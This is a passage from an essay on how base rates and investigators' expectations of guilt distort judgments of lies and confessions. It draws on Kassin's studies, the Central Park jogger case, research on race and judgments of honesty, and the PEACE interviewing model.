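If one statement in ten is a lie, the odds that a given statement is a lie are 1 to 9. Average judges label 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths as lies, so when they call a statement a lie, the odds are multiplied by 47/39, or about 1.2. That makes the odds 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12 percent. For judges who are 75 percent accurate on both truths and lies, the multiplier is 75/25, or 3, which makes the odds 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

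| Probability of a lie beforehand | After an average judge's accusation | After a 75 percent accurate judge's accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% |

An average judge's accusation changes the probability that someone is lying by at most about five points, so the final probability depends almost entirely on the starting one. Suppose a detective believes that 80 percent of the people she interviews lie, when only 10 percent do. After she calls someone a liar, her belief implies an 83 percent chance that she is right, but the true chance is 12 percent. Even if she were 75 percent accurate, she would be 92 percent sure of accusations that were right only a quarter of the time.

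The calculation also requires the accusation to add new information. If the detective calls a man a liar because she thinks most suspects lie, and then treats that verdict as further evidence against him, she counts the same expectation twice.

### Expectations about people and facts about a statement

Street uses "context" to mean mostly general expectations, whereas Levine also includes facts that bear on a particular statement. If a railway record contradicted the late employee's story, Street would class it as information about that statement, just as it would her tone of voice. The trivia experiment therefore shows how people use a base rate, but it does not test the advice to check statements against the facts.

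A supervisor can tell whether she doubts the employee or the excuse by asking whether her reason for doubt would apply whatever the employee said. The belief that people with two warnings make up excuses would apply to any excuse, whereas a railway record showing no stoppage that morning counts only against a claim that there was one.

A fact about a person is easy to confuse with a general belief when the fact matters only because of that belief. Kassin (2005), in *On the Psychology of Confessions*, gives the example of investigators who treat a husband's affair as evidence that he murdered his wife. The affair is a fact about him, but its link to murder depends on what is generally true of husbands. If 40 percent of husbands who kill their wives have had affairs, and 20 percent of other husbands have, an affair only doubles the odds of guilt. A 10 percent probability of guilt would rise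 to 18 percent.

Kassin also describes the case of Michael Crowe, a 14-year-old whose sister had been stabbed to death. Crowe apparently became a suspect because detectives thought he showed too little emotion, and he confessed after long interrogations. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his sister's blood was found on the clothes of a drifter seen in the area that night. The detectives had observed something specific about Crowe, but it was incriminating only if they were right about how a grieving brother behaves.

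Missing background knowledge can do similar damage. Detectives in Florida suspected Tom Sawyer of murder partly because he blushed and seemed embarrassed in an initial interview. They did not know he had a social anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat when he felt judged. They questioned him for 16 hours and obtained a confession, which a judge later excluded.

### Investigators who expect guilt

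In *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and 40 students watched videos that each showed four guilty and four innocent men denying a crime. Half of the students had been trained in interrogation methods. The investigators were no more accurate than the students, but they were more confident, and people with more training and experience were more likely to call the men liars. Meissner and Kassin found the same bias when they reviewed six studies of investigators or trained judges.

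This tendency may be reasonable at work, since police mostly question people they already have reason to suspect. It was less reasonable here, because the researchers had told the investigators that between a quarter and three-quarters of the men were lying. Not all professionals show this bias. In Bond and DePaulo's larger collection, professionals were less trusting than other people but still called slightly more than half of all statements true.

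An early belief in guilt can affect how investigators interpret later evidence. Steve Charman, a psychologist at Florida International University, had police officers read about a crime, estimate how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and then assess four ambiguous pieces of evidence: an alibi, a handwriting comparison, an informant's statement and the suspect's resemblance to a facial composite. Officers who initially thought the suspect was probably guilty found this evidence more incriminating, which strengthened their belief. Charman called this a "bias snowball effect" (FIU News, 2018).

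Some influence from background knowledge is rational. If other evidence points to a suspect, an informant who names him is more likely to be right. But the informant's statement then adds less than it seems to, because part of its credibility comes from evidence the officer has already counted. An officer's suspicion of a writer does not make a handwriting sample a better match. An officer who starts out 50 percent sure of guilt, and wrongly doubles the odds for each of four items that prove nothing, ends up 94 percent sure.

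Expectations can also change how a suspect behaves. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 experiment in which 52 people questioned 52 others about a mock theft. Interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. People who later heard the recordings thought these suspects sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty. An interrogator could easily take this defensiveness as independent confirmation of guilt, although the questioning had produced it. Later experiments with members of the public and police officers support this account.

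### True and false confessions

A judge who expects suspects to lie and a judge who expects them to be guilty will both disbelieve a denial. If the suspect confesses, the first judge should reject the confession and the second should accept it. For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recorded male prisoners describing the crimes they were in prison for. Each man also made up a confession to another prisoner's crime after hearing only a sentence or two about it. The researchers then played ten confessions, half of them false, to 61 students and 57 police investigators.

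| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions believed | 63% | 64% |
| False confessions believed | 46% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 48% |
| Average confidence (1–10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Overall, the judges believed 64 percent of the true confessions and 56 percent of the false ones. Most of the misplaced belief came from the investigators, since students rejected slightly more than half of the false confessions. Investigators therefore seemed to expect guilt rather than lies. Judges who only heard the confessions were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who also saw them, which again suggests that watching a speaker can make judges less accurate.

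In another experiment, the researchers told 41 participants that exactly half of the confessions were false. Investigators then judged 52 percent to be true, down from 65 percent, but they were right only 48.5 percent of the time and were still more confident than students. Knowing the correct proportion removed their bias but did not help them identify which five confessions were false.

The experiments had only ten confessions, and the proportion of false ones was probably far higher than in real police work. An officer who assumes that real confessions are usually true may well be correct. But the task may have been easier than in real cases, because the prisoners had only a few minutes to invent a story. After hours of interrogation, an innocent person may have rehearsed a false confession and learned accurate details of the crime from the police.

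Even strong evidence may not overcome belief in a confession. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to taking part in an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. According to Kassin, DNA tests had excluded all five as the source of the semen. Prosecutors argued that this showed only that the police had not caught every attacker, and juries convicted the boys. Thirteen years later, Matias Reyes, already in prison for rape and murder, said that he had acted alone, and the DNA proved to be his. The prosecutors' explanation was possible, but the test result was still more likely if the boys were innocent than if they were guilty, so it should have reduced the prosecutors' confidence in the confessions.

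### Race and judgments of honesty

Racial stereotypes are general expectations that could also distort judgments of a particular person. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues report strong evidence that American police are more likely to suspect Black people in the first place, but say there is little research on whether race affects what happens during an interrogation.

Experiments on judgments of honesty have not found that people simply disbelieve Black speakers. In *Adult’s veracity judgments of Black and White children’s statements* (2023), 593 Black and White Americans read about seven-year-olds who denied cheating on a spelling test or damaging a laptop. The evidence was ambiguous, and a photograph and name indicated each child's race. Both Black and White participants tended to believe the Black children but showed no such tendency with the White children.

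The paper describes a 2017 study in which Lloyd and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments of adults. But White participants were quicker to look at the "lie" option when the speaker was Black. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that these participants first suspected a lie and then corrected themselves to avoid seeming prejudiced. That is plausible, though where someone looks first is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

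In a 2023 study by O'Connor and colleagues, mostly White British adults rated Black children as more honest when asked directly, but associated White children more strongly with honesty in a test of automatic associations. Participants who made this association more strongly also trusted the children's testimony less. Race can therefore affect judgments in either direction, even though it has no bearing on whether a particular denial is true. The participants judged short, fictional accounts or strangers on video, so the results are weak evidence of how officers treat real suspects.

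### Looking for evidence on both sides

Those who favour judging from context can reply that most of these errors come from untested expectations, and that judges can remedy them by looking for facts that could support either conclusion. Suppose the supervisor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the late employee is lying, and the railway's log shows no stoppage. If the log would show none for 95 percent of liars and, because it is sometimes incomplete, for 5 percent of honest employees, the probability of a lie rises to 68 percent. A colleague from the same train then says, without prompting, that it did stop. If 60 percent of honest employees but only 2 percent of liars would have such a witness, the probability falls to 7 percent. A supervisor who had already made up her mind might instead decide that the colleague was covering for a friend.

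Hartwig and colleagues probably came closest to testing this approach when they taught police trainees a method that includes asking about innocent explanations for the evidence. Trained interviewers did far better than untrained ones, but they had also learned to withhold the evidence, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from considering both possibilities.

Background information alone is not enough to help judges detect lies. Street reports that in the experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw, background information helped only when the researchers encouraged judges to attend to it. In the experiments with children's testimony, information about coaching made adults too suspicious until the researchers simplified it.

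Police in England and Wales have adopted part of the remedy. Under their PEACE model of interviewing, introduced in 1992, officers should keep an open mind and test what a person says against what they know or can establish. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues cite analyses of recorded interviews in England since then, in which officers used confrontational tactics less often than information-seeking ones, though this doesn't measure how accurately they judged honesty. The review also recommends that police have evidence against a suspect before starting an interrogation that presumes guilt. This would rule out interrogations that begin with a hunch about someone's manner, as in the Sawyer and Crowe cases, but an officer could still misread the evidence.

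A more direct experiment would give two groups of judges the same file, containing some facts that suggest lying and others that suggest honesty. One group would have to write down what they would expect to find if the person were lying and if the person were honest, and revise their estimate after each fact. The researchers could then compare the groups' accuracy for truths and lies separately, since a method that only made people more trusting would raise accuracy for truths and lower it for lies.

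Street also suggests letting judges say they do not know, but warns that reducing truth bias in this way does not necessarily make judgments more accurate. Some judges can use this option more easily than others. The supervisor can wait until the railway confirms its records, but a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has heard.
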